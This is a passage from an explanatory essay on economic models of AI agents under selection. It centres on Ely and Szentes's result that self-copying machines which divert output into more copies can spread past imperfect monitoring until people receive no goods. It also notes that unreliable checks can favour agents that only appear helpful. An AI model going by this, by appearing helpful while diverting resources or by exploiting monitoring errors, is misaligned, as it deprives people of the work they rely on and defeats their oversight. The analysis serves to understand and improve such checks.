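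Prices can restrain these agents only because their objective includes profit. An agent whose only objective was its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. In Lo and Zhao's model, copies don't need an objective, because lineages with the wrong policy grow more slowly. Pinter leaves for future work the case where firms can switch to a provider whose agents divert less, which would reintroduce selection.

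### Machines that copy their own software

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) combines prices with selection and reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, machines produce output that can become either goods for people or new machines. A machine's software decides the split and copies itself onto every machine it makes. People can't change the software, but they trade the machines and choose how much electricity each one gets.

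The ideal machine makes one replacement for itself and turns the rest of its output into goods. Suppose a copying error creates a variant that makes 1.01 replacements. If buyers can see exactly what software each machine runs, the price of the variant can fall to zero. Firms then gain nothing from its extra copies and give it less electricity, so it doesn't spread. If buyers can't tell the machines apart, the variant gets the same electricity as the others and multiplies 1 per cent faster each generation. The only stable outcome is then an economy in which machines make only more machines and people get no goods.

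The main theorem is that any imperfection in what buyers can see leads to this same outcome. Hadfield and Koh call it a "stark failure" of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. Even accurate monitoring isn't enough. Suppose buyers estimate how many replacements a machine has made with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and errors become steadily rarer towards those limits. An ideal machine can then give any reading from 0.9 to 1.1, and the 1.01 variant gives a reading above 1.1 only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if people scrap all the copies whenever that happens, the variant still multiplies by 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, each generation. A variant that made 1.05 replacements would give a reading above 1.1 12.5 per cent of the time and shrink by 8 per cent a generation under the same rule, so small deviations can spread even when monitoring stops larger ones.

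But the theorem describes the eventual outcome, and better monitoring can greatly delay it. Under the scrapping rule, the 1.01 variant would need about 2,800 generations to grow from one machine in a million to half of all machines. If the largest error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, even the fastest-spreading variant would need about 280,000 generations.

The result also depends on the largest errors being rare. Ely and Szentes assume that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as its size approaches the maximum. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the 1.01 variant would exceed the limit 5 per cent of the time, and scrapping would shrink it by about 4 per cent a generation.

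The assumption that people can't change the software is a larger departure from the present. A developer today can correct a fault in an AI system and send the new version to every data centre, whereas the people in this model can only withhold resources from faulty machines or scrap them. The result applies better to a future in which AI systems build their successors and people no longer understand or alter what those successors inherit.

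### Cheaper help and better checks

Cowen began with customers who compare rival providers and move to the one that serves them best, but none of these models includes such customers. The closest substitutes are the bonuses in Lo and Zhao's model and the prices in Ely and Szentes's, and both work only as well as people can tell good agents from bad ones. Lo and Zhao also find that heavy penalties based on unreliable checks can favour agents that only appear helpful.

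Greater efficiency affects this pressure only if it changes how much compute helping needs relative to other work, or makes people's judgements more accurate. Halving the compute needed for everything leaves c unchanged, because c is a share of a copy's resources. If engineers halve only the compute needed for helping, c falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the favoured share doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, assuming perfect targeting and no self-restoration.

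Owners can also spend the savings on checks. At c = 0.1, raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent increases the favoured share from 8 to 15 per cent. In Pinter's model, when every firm checks more, useful work expands, wages rise and part of the restraint on agents disappears. Moving a little spending from additional AI compute to checking still makes people better off. The gain would probably be smaller if the checker were another copy of the same AI model, since it would tend to miss mistakes it would have made itself.
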